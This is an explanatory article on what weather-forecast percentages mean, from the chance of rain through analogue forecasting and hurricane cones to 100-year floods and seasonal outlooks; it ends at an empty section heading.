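The chance of rain in an American forecast, or probability of precipitation (PoP), is the probability that at least 0.01 inch will fall at any given point in the forecast area during a stated period. Melted snow counts towards that amount, but a trace of rain isn't measurable, according to the National Weather Service's *Zone Forecast Terminology*. The forecasting company AccuWeather uses the same threshold, and its meteorologist Geoff Cornish told Puleo (2021), in *Answering TikTok*, that 0.01 inch makes "a small, underwhelming puddle". The percentage doesn't depend on how long or how hard it rains, so a 90% chance may refer to a brief light shower and a 20% chance to a cloudburst.

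The Travelers Weather Service in Hartford, Connecticut, began giving the public the chance of rain as a percentage in 1955. The Weather Bureau, as the National Weather Service was then called, tried this in Los Angeles in 1956 and San Francisco in 1957. *Point and Area Precipitation Probability Forecasts* (Winkler and Murphy, 1975) dates the start of the nationwide programme to 1965, and the American Meteorological Society dates it to 1966.

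Experts did not agree at first on what the new percentages meant. In 1968 J. H. Curtiss, a mathematician at the University of Miami, listed four plausible meanings: the chance of rain somewhere in the area, the chance of rain over all of it, the fraction of it that would get wet, and the chance of rain at one point. Many of the colleagues he asked said that the percentages meant nothing, and a distinguished weather researcher chose the chance of rain somewhere in the area. In the early 1970s Winkler and Murphy asked almost 700 weather service forecasters which definition they preferred. Only 40.1% chose the official one, while 35.6% preferred the chance of rain somewhere in the area and 14.5% the share of the area expected to get wet. Some used unofficial definitions when preparing forecasts.

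### Thresholds and periods elsewhere

Nearly all weather apps show a percentage for rain, which users often misunderstand for lack of context (Imperatrice 2026, *Que signifie vraiment le pourcentage de pluie sur les applications météo ?*). The event the percentage refers to varies between forecasters. The table compares the American definition with those in the Government of Canada's *Guide to public weather forecasts*, the Met Office's *What does this forecast mean?*, Apple's *HourWeather* (documentation for app developers), and the British website TheWeatherOutlook.

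| Forecaster | Smallest amount that counts | Place | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Weather Service | 0.01 inch (0.25 mm) | Any given point in the forecast area | Stated in the forecast, such as "this afternoon" |
| Government of Canada | 0.2 mm of rain or 0.2 cm of snow | Any random point in the forecast region | The forecast period, such as "tonight" |
| Met Office | 0.1 mm in one hour, or 0.3 mm in three | A specific location | The one or three hours starting at the time shown |
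| Apple | No amount given | The requested location | One hour |
| TheWeatherOutlook | No amount given | Somewhere within a grid of varying size | One hour |

A shower that leaves 0.15 mm in an hour counts as rain in the Met Office's hourly forecast, but it is below the American and Canadian thresholds. It is also below the Met Office's three-hour threshold if the other two hours are dry. According to the Met Office's *About our forecasts*, forecasts are hourly for the first two days and three-hourly for days three to seven. The percentages for a Saturday can therefore change once it is within two days, even if the forecasters still expect the same weather.

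Apps also label their hours differently. The Met Office's percentage for 14:00 covers the hour from 14:00 to 15:00. According to Country Life's *How do weather forecasters figure out a percentage chance of rain?*, the forecasting company MeteoGroup's figure for 14:00 covered the hour from 13:00 to 14:00. Two apps with the same forecast could therefore appear to disagree by an hour about when the rain will come.

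Canada adopted percentages in the early 1980s, after news directors had lobbied for clearer forecasts. Its public forecasts now show only 30, 40, 60 and 70%. *Changes to Probability of Precipitation (POP) Forecasts* (2001) announced that all regions would stop giving figures below 30% or above 70%. At 80% or more, a word such as "rain" replaces the description of the sky. At 20% or less, the forecast doesn't mention precipitation, so a "mix of sun and cloud" can still come with a 20% chance of rain. The government also doesn't permit 50%, which Better Farming's *How best to interpret those precipitation forecasts* compares to a coin toss. A forecaster who believes the chance is 50% has to choose 40 or 60%. This adds only 0.01 to her expected Brier score, but readers can't tell that she thought the chance was 50%.

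TheWeatherOutlook's percentage differs most from the others. Readers can generate an hourly forecast there from the Met Office's or Météo-France's models. A 50% chance in that forecast refers to rain falling somewhere in the grid, so the chance at any one garden could be much lower.

### One percentage for many points

The chance of rain may differ from point to point within a forecast area. In *What Does the "Probability of Precipitation" Mean?*, National Weather Service scientists Schaefer and Livingston (1988) worked out what a single percentage for the whole area then means. They imagined a network of *N* rain gauges that completely samples the area. They published the argument as a journal paper in 1990.

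For each gauge, let *R* be 1 if measurable rain falls there during the period and 0 if it doesn't. If a large number of identical storm systems passed over the gauge, the average of *R* would be the share that brought rain, which is the point probability *p*. The PoP for the area is the average of the point probabilities:

PoP = (*p*₁ + *p*₂ + … + *p*ₙ) ÷ *N*

The share of the area that gets wet on a particular day, called the areal coverage, is the average of the *R* values:

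coverage = (*R*₁ + *R*₂ + … + *R*ₙ) ÷ *N*

The expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values, and the expected value of each *R* is its *p*. The expected coverage is therefore the same average as in the first formula:

expected coverage = PoP

This holds whether rain at one gauge makes rain at the next more likely, less likely or neither.

Schaefer and Livingston give an example with three points whose chances of rain are 10%, 30% and 50%. The PoP is 30%, the same as if every point had a 30% chance. But 30% is the right figure for only one of the three, so "any given point" in the American definition is strictly correct only when the chance is uniform. Canada's "any random point" is more precise, because a point picked at random from the three has exactly a 30% chance of rain. Still, a resident of the wet side of a mountain should expect a higher chance of rain than the average.

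Schaefer and Livingston argue that a 20% PoP is a forecast of 20% *expected* coverage, though forecasters have sometimes resisted the idea that it forecasts coverage at all. On any particular day the coverage may be zero or total. If the forecasts were perfect, an average of 20% of the area would get wet over all the 20% forecasts in a season. They thought serious users would find this explanation more useful than one about the same weather pattern repeating itself.

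The National Weather Service's *Precipitation Probability* states that a 40% chance does not mean rain over 40% of the area at a given time. This is consistent with the derivation, which averages over many forecasts and counts the total area wetted during the whole period. A narrow band of showers might cover a tenth of a county at any moment and still wet all of it by evening.

### The chance of rain somewhere in the area

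The area probability is the chance that at least one gauge gets measurable rain. It is at least as high as the chance at any one gauge, and therefore at least as high as the PoP. The point probabilities alone don't determine it, because it also depends on how rain at the different gauges is related. The table shows three possibilities for the 10%, 30% and 50% gauges.

| How the three gauges are related | Area probability | Expected coverage if it rains anywhere | PoP |
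|---|---|---|---|
| Rain never reaches more than one of them | 90% | 33% | 30% |
| They are independent | 68.5% | 44% | 30% |
| The 10% gauge gets rain only if the 30% gauge does, which gets it only if the 50% gauge does | 50% | 60% | 30% |

In each row the area probability multiplied by the coverage gives the PoP. Schaefer and Livingston give this as a second definition:

PoP = area probability × coverage expected if it rains somewhere

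The probability of precipitation (PoP) for an area equals the chance that it rains anywhere in the area multiplied by the average share of the area that gets rain when it does. Cases in which it rains nowhere add nothing to the average because their coverage is zero. For example, thunderstorms might be equally likely to develop on two summer days, with a 20% chance of rain somewhere in the area on each. If the storms on one day would merge into a large complex covering 80% of the area, the PoP would be 16%. If only one or two storms would form on the other day and cover 10% of the area, the PoP would be 2%.

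Area probabilities can be very different from point probabilities for rare events. ECMWF gives the example of a 70% risk of more than 40 mm of rain in 24 hours somewhere in Belgium, with a risk of only 10% at Brussels Airport. If 10% is typical of the whole country, such rain would cover about a seventh of Belgium on average when it fell. A traveller at the airport needs the 10% figure, but a flood forecaster may need the probability for a river's whole catchment, because heavy rain can cause flooding far downstream. The forecaster may also need the chance that the catchment's total rainfall exceeds some volume, which cannot be calculated from point probabilities alone.

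### "Confidence times area"

Many explanations of the chance of rain use a popular version of Schaefer and Livingston's second formula, which multiplies the forecaster's confidence that rain will develop by the share of the area she expects to get wet. In one National Weather Service example, a forecaster is 80% certain that rain will develop but expects it to cover only half the area, so the chance is 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%. In another, she is only 40% certain of rain but expects any rain to cover the whole area, so the chance is 0.4 × 1.0, also 40%. *What does a percent chance of rain mean?* (2024), by the University of Wisconsin's Weather Guys, gives the example of rain that is certain to fall over 60% of the area, which makes a 60% chance.

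These calculations are right if "confidence" means the area probability and "area" means the coverage if it does rain. But "confidence" can easily be read as how certain the forecaster is about her forecast in general. A forecaster who is 95% sure that the whole county will stay dry is very confident, but the number that belongs in the formula is 5%.

A forecaster can also count the possibility of a dry day twice. Suppose she expects 40% of the county to get wet, having already allowed for a 20% chance that no rain develops. The PoP is then 40%, and multiplying by the 80% chance that rain develops would wrongly lower it to 32%.

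The word "confidence" has led to explanations that seem to contradict one another. McGill University says that a 60% PoP does not mean a forecaster is 60% confident of rain, but then gives a formula that starts with "confidence". David Phillips, a climatologist with Canada's weather service, says in Cottage Life's *What meteorologists actually mean when they estimate precipitation amounts* that the percentage reflects the meteorologist's confidence that "you'll see precipitation in that forecast area". Phillips is right if he means rain where "you" are. A forecaster's confidence that it will rain at one point is the PoP itself, while confidence that it will rain somewhere in the area is only the first factor in the formula. In 2021 a TikTok video with millions of views said that a 30% chance means rain is certain to fall over 30% of the area. That is one of many combinations that give 30%,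 the one in which confidence is 100%.

The formula is true of any consistent set of rain probabilities, but forecasters don't have to use it to produce them. The percentages in the Met Office's app now come from blended ensemble forecasts, according to the Met Office's *Why probability is the key to future weather forecasts*. If 40 of 50 ensemble members bring rain somewhere in a county, and those 40 wet half of it on average, the share of members with rain at each point will average 40% across the county. This matches the formula's 0.8 × 0.5, though nobody did that multiplication.

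### The St. Louis experiment

Winkler and Murphy tested whether forecasters could distinguish between these probabilities. From November 1972 to March 1973, fourteen forecasters at the weather service's St. Louis office made extra forecasts whenever they were on public duty. For each 12-hour period they gave eight numbers: the average point probability for the metropolitan area, the probabilities at five specific gauges, the area probability, and the expected coverage. The researchers gave them written definitions, repeated on every response sheet, and used 20 gauges to represent the area. The forecasters made forecasts for three periods on each of 257 occasions, producing 771 sets of numbers.

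The forecasters' point forecasts were very good. The average point probability was about 23%, and measurable rain fell at the average gauge in 22.7% of the periods. Repeating climatology would not have matched this, because the long-term rate at the official gauge for those months was 18.4%. The forecasters also gave the same number for the average point probability and the expected coverage, which should be equal, 93% of the time. They gave all five gauges the same probability in 80% of the sets. This was mostly justified, since the gauges were either all wet or all dry in 87.5% of the periods.

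The area probabilities were much worse. They averaged 24.0%, but rain fell at one or more of the 20 gauges in 33.2% of the periods. In 59 sets the forecaster gave the whole area a lower chance than one of the points inside it, which cannot be right. In three-quarters of the sets all eight numbers were identical, which would be correct only if any rain in the area reached every gauge. In rainy periods, rain reached 68% of the gauges on average, compared with the roughly 95% implied by the forecasters' averages, and it reached all 20 in only about a third of those periods.

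In *Subjective Probability Forecasting Experiments in Meteorology* (1973), a preliminary account of the trial, Murphy and Winkler checked whether the forecasters had confused the two kinds of coverage. In 91% of the sets, the area probability multiplied by the stated coverage was less than the average point probability. This happens when the stated coverage already allows for the chance of no rain, so the forecasters had followed the instructions. Murphy and Winkler concluded that the area probability was most likely the problem.

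One plausible reason is that the forecasters issued point probabilities every day and could compare them with the official gauge, but didn't routinely issue area probabilities. Winkler and Murphy thought some feedback might fix the problem. They also warned that the results might not apply elsewhere. St. Louis has no mountains or coast to make one part of the area wetter than another, and winter rain tends to be widespread. Summer thunderstorms would probably have produced a larger gap between point and area probabilities. Five of the forecasters also made 83% of the forecasts.

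The definition also matters to the public. A St. Louis forecaster who accurately applied the area definition would have issued percentages nearly 1.5 times as high as those of a colleague who used the official one. Both forecasters could still have been perfectly calibrated, because they were forecasting different events.

### Combining hours and days

Chances of rain in successive periods combine in the same way as chances at neighbouring points. ECMWF uses the example of a 40% chance in one period and a 20% chance in the next. The chance of rain in at least one of them is

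40% + 20% − chance of rain in both

Suppose the chance of rain is 40% in one period and 20% in the next. If it rains in the second period only when it has also rained in the first, the chance of rain in both is 20%, and the combined chance, meaning the chance of rain in at least one period, is 40%. If a front will bring rain to one period or the other but never both, the combined chance is 60%. If the two periods are independent, the chance of rain in both is 0.4 × 0.2, or 8%, and the combined chance is 52%. A forecaster can't tell which case applies from the two percentages alone, but can from an ensemble, because each member is a continuous sequence of weather and the forecaster can count the members with rain in at least one period.

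A forecast for a longer period therefore gives a higher probability but less precise timing. ECMWF suggests that a "70% risk" of more than 40 mm in 24 hours at some time between Friday and Sunday may be a stronger message than 30% for each day. If the three days were independent, 30% for each would give 66% for the whole period, close to the 70% in ECMWF's example.

Two days with the same daily chance of rain can have very different hourly chances. Inside Science's *How Do Daily Weather Forecasts Relate To Hourly Forecasts?* (2014) describes two days that each have a 50% chance of rain, one with a 10 to 20% chance in each of several hours and the other with a 40 to 50% chance. Peter Neilley, who ran forecasting at The Weather Company, the business behind The Weather Channel's website, explained that rain in one hour is nearly independent of rain in the others on the first day, as with thunderstorms.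 On the second day the hours are closely linked, as with a hurricane that brings rain from dawn to dusk if it strikes. Hourly chances tend to be much lower than the daily chance in summer, when most rain comes from thunderstorms, and closer to it in winter.

Drizzle can push the daily chance even higher if the hourly and daily thresholds are the same. Suppose 0.004 inch falls in each of five hours. The day's total is 0.02 inch, which counts as measurable rain, although no single hour reached the 0.01-inch threshold. A forecaster certain of this drizzle would correctly give 0% for every hour and 100% for the day. The Met Office avoids this by raising its threshold in proportion to the length of the period, so any three-hour period with at least 0.3 mm must include an hour with at least 0.1 mm.

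Its hourly forecasts allow for small timing errors by including predictions for the hours on either side, so the 15:00 forecast also draws on those for 14:00 and 16:00. The weather symbol shows the predominant weather, so a cloud without raindrops can appear next to a 20% chance of rain.

### Scattered showers or a late front

The National Weather Service's two examples of a 40% chance of rain have different consequences for a farmer with fields at opposite ends of the county. If a front has a 40% chance of arriving and would wet everything, both fields get rain 40% of the time and both stay dry 60% of the time. If showers have an 80% chance of developing and would wet half the county at random, each field still has a 40% chance of rain, but both get rain only 20% of the time and at least one does 60% of the time. A farmer who needs one dry field to cut hay is better off with the showers,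 which are half as likely to wet both fields.

The wording of a forecast sometimes shows which kind of rain to expect. The National Weather Service pairs its percentages with two sets of terms, one for uncertainty and one for coverage. At 20% a forecaster may write "slight chance" or "isolated", at 30 to 50% "chance" or "scattered", and at 60 to 70% "likely" or "numerous". "Scattered showers" and "a chance of rain" can therefore both mean 40%, but only the first describes how the rain will be spread out.

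Hourly percentages are a less reliable clue, because a front of uncertain timing can produce the same percentages as showers. When each of ten hours has a 10% chance of rain, the chance of rain at some point in the period is 65% if showers occur independently from hour to hour. It is 100% if a front is certain to bring one hour of rain but is equally likely to do so in any of the ten. Weather & Radar's *How to read rain forecasts*, a guide to a phone app, points out that the chance of a shower can be fairly low at any one time while the risk lasts all day.

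As the day approaches and the front's speed becomes clear, its hourly percentages usually rise towards 100% in one hour and fall towards zero in the rest. Showers form and die out quickly, so their hourly percentages may stay near 10% until they appear on radar. Weather & Radar tells users to check the radar if they are unsure whether they will get wet.

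## Percentages taken from past cases

A forecaster can also estimate the chance of rain without running a model, by counting how often rain followed similar days in the past. The mathematician Jordan Ellenberg described the simplest version in a radio feature from the Boston public broadcaster GBH (2014). The forecaster finds 1,000 days in the records with weather like today's. If it rained the day after 200 of them, the chance of rain tomorrow is 20%.

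Someone still has to decide which days count as "like today". Suppose Albany has 40 years of records, and the forecaster uses only days within 45 days of today's date, because January weather is a poor guide to July. That leaves 3,640 days. She keeps the tenth with air pressure closest to today's, which is 364 days. She then keeps the tenth of those with the most similar wind, which leaves about 36, and the tenth of those with the most similar temperature, which leaves about 4. If she also matches humidity, she may have no days left.

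Each condition she adds leaves days that are more like today, but fewer of them, so the percentage becomes less reliable. If the days are independent, a share of 20% has a standard error of 2 percentage points with 364 cases, 7 points with 36, and 20 points with 4. In practice, pressure, wind and temperature tend to vary together, so the number of matching days falls more slowly than this. But four numbers at one place describe very little of the weather, and a forecast for several days ahead depends on conditions thousands of kilometres away.

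### The wait for a good match

Meteorologists call a past situation similar to the present one an analogue. Lorenz had found that small errors grow in his three equations, and in 1969 he looked for analogues to see how fast real weather diverges from nearly identical states. He searched five years of upper-air data, recorded twice a day at three levels over the Northern Hemisphere, or about 3,650 states. He found "numerous mediocre analogues but no truly good ones".

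A longer record would not have helped much. Van Den Dool (1994) estimated in *Searching for analogues, how long must we wait?* that it would take about 10³⁰ years to observe two flow patterns that match to within measurement error over an area as large as a hemisphere. The universe, by comparison, is about 1.4 × 10¹⁰ years old. The wait is so long because it grows exponentially with the number of independent features that have to match. In the Albany example, each extra feature multiplied the record needed by ten, and at that rate 30 features would take 10³⁰ days.

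Forecasters can therefore match only a few features over a small area. According to *Why Past ENSO Cases Aren't the Key to Predicting the Current Case*, an article about forecasts of El Niño, any choice of what to match leaves out something relevant, and even small differences in the matched features can soon grow into large ones. The problem is worse for seasonal forecasters because the record of past El Niño years is far shorter than the record of days.

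### Matching past forecasts

The modern version of the method, the analog ensemble, finds past *forecasts* that resemble today's and looks up the weather that followed them. Because the weather model already accounts for how distant conditions will affect Albany on Wednesday, the forecaster can ignore the rest of the hemisphere and match only what the model predicts near Albany. The method also corrects for the model's systematic errors, because the matching forecasts contain the same errors. If the model tends to predict 20 mm of rain when 10 mm falls, a forecast of 20 mm will match past forecasts that were usually followed by about 10 mm.

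Hamill and Whitaker (2006), in *Probabilistic Quantitative Precipitation Forecasts Based on Reforecast Analogs*, describe a theoretical case with a nearly endless archive of past forecasts, an unchanged model and a stable climate. Many past forecasts would be almost identical to today's, and the weather that followed them would give the correct probabilities whatever the model's faults. If the model had no skill, the matches would be a random set of days and the method would give the climatological probabilities. As the model improved, the percentages would move towards 0 and 100% and stay calibrated.

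No such archive exists, so they simplified. They used reforecasts that NOAA had made with a single model for every day from 1979 to 2003. For each day they took the average rainfall of a 15-member ensemble at 16 grid points, about 250 km apart, around the place of interest. They compared it with the average at the same 16 points in every forecast for the same number of days ahead, within 45 days of the same date in the other years. The distance between two forecasts was

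√(average over the 16 points of (today's rainfall − past rainfall)²)

They kept the dates with the smallest distances, trying sets of 10, 25, 50 and 75, and looked up the rain that had fallen on those dates on a much finer 32 km grid. The percentage is the share of those dates on which the event happened. If at least 10 mm fell at a grid point on 20 of the 50 closest dates, the chance of at least 10 mm there is 40%. The finer grid also adds local detail that the model lacks, such as rain falling mostly on one side of a mountain range, because the rain on the matching dates will have followed the same pattern.

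The table shows the skill of these percentages relative to climatology, for two amounts of rain in 24 hours across the contiguous United States.

| Event | Days ahead | Raw ensemble | Analogues | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 2.5 mm | 1 | 8% | 40% | 41% |
| | 3 | −11% | 26% | 26% |
| | 6 | −26% | 9% | 8% |
| More than 25 mm | 1 | 5% | 18% | 19% |
| | 3 | −6% | 9% | 8% |
| | 6 | −6% | 2% | 2% |

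Analogues turned forecasts that were mostly worse than climatology into useful ones, but logistic regression on the same archive did about as well. Most of the gain therefore came from the 25 years of past forecasts and not from the matching. Analogues are more convenient, because once the forecaster has the dates she can count any event, whereas a regression has to be fitted again for every threshold. The raw ensemble was also easy to improve on, since it came from a coarse version of a 1998 model. In a separate comparison with the US ensemble then in operation, Whitaker, Hamill and Wei (*New Experimental PQPF products from CDC*) reported a gain of two to three days of lead time in some cases.

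Hamill and Whitaker found that the simplest matching made the percentages a little too low at short range. Light rain is more common than heavy rain, so the closest matches to a wet forecast were more often slightly drier than slightly wetter. They fixed this by comparing ranks instead of amounts, so that the 40th wettest forecast in the archive was matched with others of about the same rank. Matching on forecast moisture in the air as well as rainfall helped slightly. Adding temperature and wind made the percentages worse for the first few days, because each added variable made the matched days less similar in rainfall.

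They also tested a correction that works like the quantile mapping in the National Blend of Models. It made the heavy-rain percentages worse at most lead times. In northern Mississippi in August, the model forecast heavy rain less often than it fell, so the correction raised a forecast of 30 mm to about 45 mm. But the model was poor at predicting which August days would be wet, and on days when it forecast heavy rain, less fell on average than it forecast. Calculating the percentages from what happened on those days avoids this mistake.

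Delle Monache, Eckel and colleagues (2013), in *Probabilistic weather prediction with an analog ensemble*, began from a single forecast instead of an ensemble and searched separately for each place and lead time. They compared several variables at once, such as wind speed, wind direction and temperature, using the distance

sum over the variables of (weight ÷ standard deviation) × √(sum of squared differences)

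The squared differences cover the hour of interest and the forecast times just before and after it, so that a forecast of rising wind matches past forecasts of rising wind. Dividing by each variable's standard deviation puts the variables on a common scale. If the standard deviation at some site is 2 metres a second for wind forecasts and 8°C for temperature forecasts, and both variables have equal weight, a past forecast that differs from today's by 1 metre a second is as close as one that differs by 4°C.

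The analogue method was tested on forecasts of wind and temperature up to two days ahead at 550 American weather stations in the spring and summer of 2011, using an archive that covered little more than a year. It was at least as skilful as logistic regression applied to the same forecasts. Because the method needs only one run of the model to produce a set of possible outcomes, a forecasting centre can use its computer time to run the model on a finer grid.

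How long the archive must be depends on the event. Hamill, Hagedorn and Whitaker (2008), in *Calibration of Probabilistic ECMWF and GFS Temperature and Precipitation Forecasts Using Reforecasts*, found that short-range temperature forecasts don't need a long one, but rain forecasts and longer-range temperature forecasts benefit from it. In their study, a ten-year-old American model, once corrected, had more skill than ECMWF's much newer model had without correction. But each time a centre changes its model, it has to rerun decades of forecasts to keep a long archive, or match today's forecast against those of a different model. If the archive holds only two or three forecasts of extreme rain at a desert station, the closest matches to the next one will mostly be milder days.

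### The hurricane cone

The US National Hurricane Center measures how wrong its own past forecasts have been and assumes that the present forecast will be wrong by similar amounts, rather than looking for past storms similar to the present one.

Forecasters at the National Hurricane Center predict where the middle of a storm will be at set times up to five days ahead. They draw a circle around each predicted position, and the cone on their maps is the area the circles sweep out along the track. According to the Center's *Definition of the NHC Track Forecast Cone*, each circle is sized to contain two-thirds of the Center's forecast errors over a five-year period (2021–2025 for the 2026 season). The table gives the radii.

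| Hours ahead | Atlantic | Eastern and central North Pacific |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 39 nautical miles (72 km) | 37 (69 km) |
| 48 | 62 (115 km) | 56 (104 km) |
| 72 | 95 (176 km) | 78 (144 km) |
| 96 | 134 (248 km) | 106 (196 km) |
| 120 | 200 (370 km) | 138 (256 km) |

When the cone first appeared in 2002, each radius was the average error of the previous ten years. The National Hurricane Center (2026) has used the two-thirds rule since 2007. Most of the Atlantic circles are 4 to 8% smaller than in 2025, because the forecasts have improved.

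The two-thirds share applies to each circle separately. A storm is inside a circle only if it is in the right place at the right time, so one that moves in the forecast direction but too slowly can be far outside its circle and still be inside the cone. In the 2024 edition of its definition of the cone, the National Hurricane Center estimated that the whole five-day track stays within the cone roughly 60 to 70% of the time. James Franklin, a former chief of its hurricane forecasters, said in Scientific American's *How to Decode a Hurricane Forecast* that "the cone is designed to fail one third of the time".

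The circles are the same size for every storm in an ocean basin throughout a season. A fast storm's cone looks longer because its forecast positions are further apart, but the cone's width doesn't depend on how well the models agree. The spread of an ensemble such as ECMWF's for Katrina does change from one day to the next. The cone's reference class is all of the Center's forecasts for that basin over five years, for easy and hard storms together, so the two-thirds figure could be right on average but far too high for an erratic storm.

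The cone also covers only the storm's centre. It doesn't show the storm's size, the strength of its winds or where the sea will flood the coast. Many people take the cone's edge for the limit of the danger. In 2022 Hurricane Ian came ashore near Fort Myers, Florida, less than 36 hours after the official track had pointed to the Tampa Bay area. Ian stayed near the cone's right-hand edge, but its surge caused major flooding as far south as Naples, well outside the cone (Henson, 2026, *Check out the brand-new hurricane ‘cone of uncertainty’ graphics arriving this season*).

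During the 2026 season the Center also published an experimental cone and took comments on it until 30 November. To draw it, the Center splits each past error into two parts, how far the storm was ahead of or behind the forecast and how far it was to the left or right. Timing errors are larger, especially at four and five days, and a circle big enough to cover them extends just as far to the sides of the track. The experimental cone instead uses ellipses, with axes based on the 90th percentile of each kind of error, and the National Hurricane Center (2026) expects the storm's centre to be inside each ellipse 90% of the time. Robbie Berg, who coordinates the Center's warnings, told Henson that the change mostly makes the cone longer.

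If the two errors were independent and followed bell curves, an ellipse whose half-axes were the 90th percentiles of those errors would contain the storm's centre only 74% of the time, because either error can put the centre outside it. To contain the centre 90% of the time, the axes would have to be about 30% longer.

### A thousand simulated tracks

The cone doesn't show the chance of hurricane-force wind in a particular place, such as Atlantic City. The Center's first answer, introduced for Hurricane Alicia in 1983, was a "strike probability", the chance that a storm's centre would pass within 50 nautical miles to the right of a place or 75 to the left. The limit is wider on the left because a Northern Hemisphere hurricane's winds are usually stronger on the right-hand side of its path, which is the side a town is on when the storm passes to its left.

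In 2006 the Center replaced this with probabilities of wind at each location. The event is a sustained wind (a one-minute average, ten metres above the ground) of at least 34, 50 or 64 knots, which is 39, 58 or 74 miles an hour. The highest of these is hurricane force. The method, as CIRA's *Tropical Cyclone Wind Speed Probabilities* explains it, is a Monte Carlo calculation developed at a Colorado State University institute and NOAA:

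1. Start from the official forecast track and add errors drawn at random from those of the past five years, along the track and across it. A storm that is ahead of the forecast after one day is probably still ahead after two, so each draw depends on the previous one.
2. Do the same for the storm's strength, and weaken it where the simulated track crosses land.
3. Estimate how far the strong winds extend from the centre, using typical sizes for a storm of that strength, the storm's present size, and past errors in such estimates.
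4. Repeat until there are 1,000 simulated storms, and count those that bring the wind to the place in question.

Brown, of the National Hurricane Center, gives an example in which 100 of 1,000 possible storms bring hurricane-force wind to Atlantic City, so the chance is 10%. Each storm is the forecasters' single predicted track with errors from their past forecasts added, whereas ensemble members are computed from equations of motion. The percentages come in two forms, one for the whole period from now until a given hour and one for each 12-hour step. The first cannot fall as the period gets longer.

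The original version drew its errors from all recent forecasts, as the cone still does. CIRA then tested a version that sorts past forecasts into three groups by how much the track models disagreed, and uses only the group that matches the current storm. For Hurricane Frances in 2004, errors from the low-disagreement group raised the percentages near the forecast track, and errors from the high-disagreement group spread them over a wider area. The National Hurricane Center (2024) listed the spread of the track models among the inputs to its probabilities. As in Albany, the drawback is a smaller sample, since the percentages for each storm now come from about a third as many past errors.

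For flooding from the sea, the Center fixes the percentage instead of the threshold. It simulates up to 1,000 storms based on the official forecast and past errors, works out the water level along the coast for each, and maps the depth that the water has a 10% chance of exceeding at each spot. A figure of two metres on this map is a reasonable worst case, meaning that in nine cases out of ten the water at that spot should be no deeper.

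### Severe weather within 25 miles

Tornadoes are so small that the chance of one hitting a given point would nearly always round to zero. The Storm Prediction Center, which forecasts severe thunderstorms for the US weather service, therefore gives the chance of an event within 25 miles of a point. It issues separate percentages for tornadoes, hail at least an inch across, and damaging thunderstorm gusts, officially those of 58 miles an hour or more. That speed, 50 knots, is also one of the hurricane thresholds, but there it refers to a one-minute average, not a gust of a few seconds.

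A circle with a radius of 25 miles covers about 1,960 square miles. Suppose the forecast gives a 10% chance of a tornado within 25 miles of a farmhouse, that there would be only one tornado, and that its path would cover one square mile of the circle. The chance that a tornado hits the farmhouse is then 10% ÷ 1,960, or about 1 in 20,000. The forecast is still serious, because on most days in most places the chance of a tornado within 25 miles is well below 1%.

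The old strike probability also counted an event near a place as an event at that place. Its replacement gives the chance of wind at the place itself, which is possible because a hurricane's strong winds can cover hundreds of kilometres. A 10% chance of hurricane-force wind in Atlantic City is the chance that people there will experience it, whereas a 10% tornado outlook is the chance of a tornado somewhere in or around the city. Towns ten miles apart will usually get the same tornado figure because the circles around them largely overlap.

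Storm Prediction Center forecasters set their percentages by combining model guidance with their own judgement, rather than by a fixed count of past cases. They later check whether the percentages were calibrated by comparing them with reports of tornadoes, hail and wind. A tornado that crosses empty country may go unreported, however, and the forecast is then scored as if no tornado had occurred.

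### The 100-year flood

A "100-year flood" at a point on a river is a flow with a 1% chance of being reached or exceeded in any one year. The 100 years are its return period, the average time between such floods, and the inverse of the yearly chance. If the years are independent, the chance of at least one in *n* years is

1 − 0.99ⁿ

A 100-year flood has a 1% chance of happening in any given year. The chance of at least one is 10% over 10 years, 26% over 30 years (the length of many mortgages) and 63% over 100 years. It passes 50% after 69 years. Despite the name, a flood this year doesn't lower the chance for next year. The 1% applies to a single place, so among 1,000 river gauges far enough apart to flood independently, about ten would have a 100-year flood in an average year.

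Few rivers have a record much longer than a century, and many have only a few decades. Hydrologists therefore estimate the 1% flood by fitting a curve to the yearly peaks. US agencies normally use the log-Pearson type III curve, which is a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, adjusted for lopsidedness.

An invented river shows how uncertain the result is. Its annual peak is typically 1,000 cubic metres a second, and in two years out of three it is between about 600 and 1,650. If the logarithms of the peaks follow a bell curve, the true 1% flood is 3,200. Someone who has 50 years of peaks and knows the shape of the curve will usually get an estimate between 2,450 and 4,180. A wall built for either figure would be labelled as protection against the 100-year flood, but the lower wall would be overtopped about once in 27 years and the higher one about once in 470.

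The shape of the curve is an assumption. Another standard curve, the Gumbel, can match the bell curve on this river's typical peak and its 10-year flood, which 50 years of data show fairly well. It then puts the 1% flood at 3,020, close to the bell curve's 3,200. But the two curves soon differ more for rarer floods. A flow of 4,120 is the 1,000-year flood on the Gumbel curve and roughly the 430-year flood on the bell curve, and 50 peaks are too few to show which is right.

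The hydrologist Klemes, at Canada's National Hydrology Research Institute, thought the approach was weak for this reason. Engineers fit curves chosen in advance and ignore the weather and river processes that produced the floods. In his view, their results show what would happen if the assumed curve were correct, but the engineers don't check whether it is. He was unimpressed by the usual defence that the data are scarce, the physics is poorly understood, and planners cannot wait. Planners do have to build something, but they could treat a 1,000-year flood estimate from 50 years of data as mostly a product of the chosen curve.

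The calculation also assumes that the recorded years are a fair sample of future years. A new suburb upstream sends rain to the river faster, a dam holds it back, and warmer air can carry more moisture to a storm. If the invented river's peaks all rise by 10%, the chance of exceeding 3,200 in a year goes from 1% to about 1.6%, and the chance over 30 years from 26% to 39%. A rise that small would be hard to detect in 50 peaks that vary as much as these do. Hydrologists can drop the oldest years to get closer to present conditions, but that leaves fewer floods for estimating the rare ones.

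## What the percentages in a seasonal outlook refer to

Forecasters in November can't predict the weather in Albany on 20 January, because small errors in a forecast's starting state grow large enough to make it useless within about two weeks. They can still say something about the average temperature from December to February, because some influences on the weather change slowly. The strongest is usually the temperature of the tropical Pacific. During an El Niño, unusually warm water stays in the central and eastern tropical Pacific for months, and the thunderstorms that normally form over Indonesia move east with it. According to NOAA, a very strong El Niño will probably shift the jet stream over the United States southward and eastward, which raises the odds of stormy weather across the South, although forecasters can't say months ahead when individual storms will occur.

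Averaging over a season makes an influence such as El Niño easier to see. Suppose that daily temperatures in a town typically differ from normal by 5°C, and that the weather changes about every five days. A 90-day winter then contains 18 spells of weather, and its average temperature typically differs from normal by 5 ÷ √18, or about 1.2°C. If El Niño adds half a degree throughout the winter, that is a tenth of the daily variation but about 40% of the variation between winters.

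### Three equal categories

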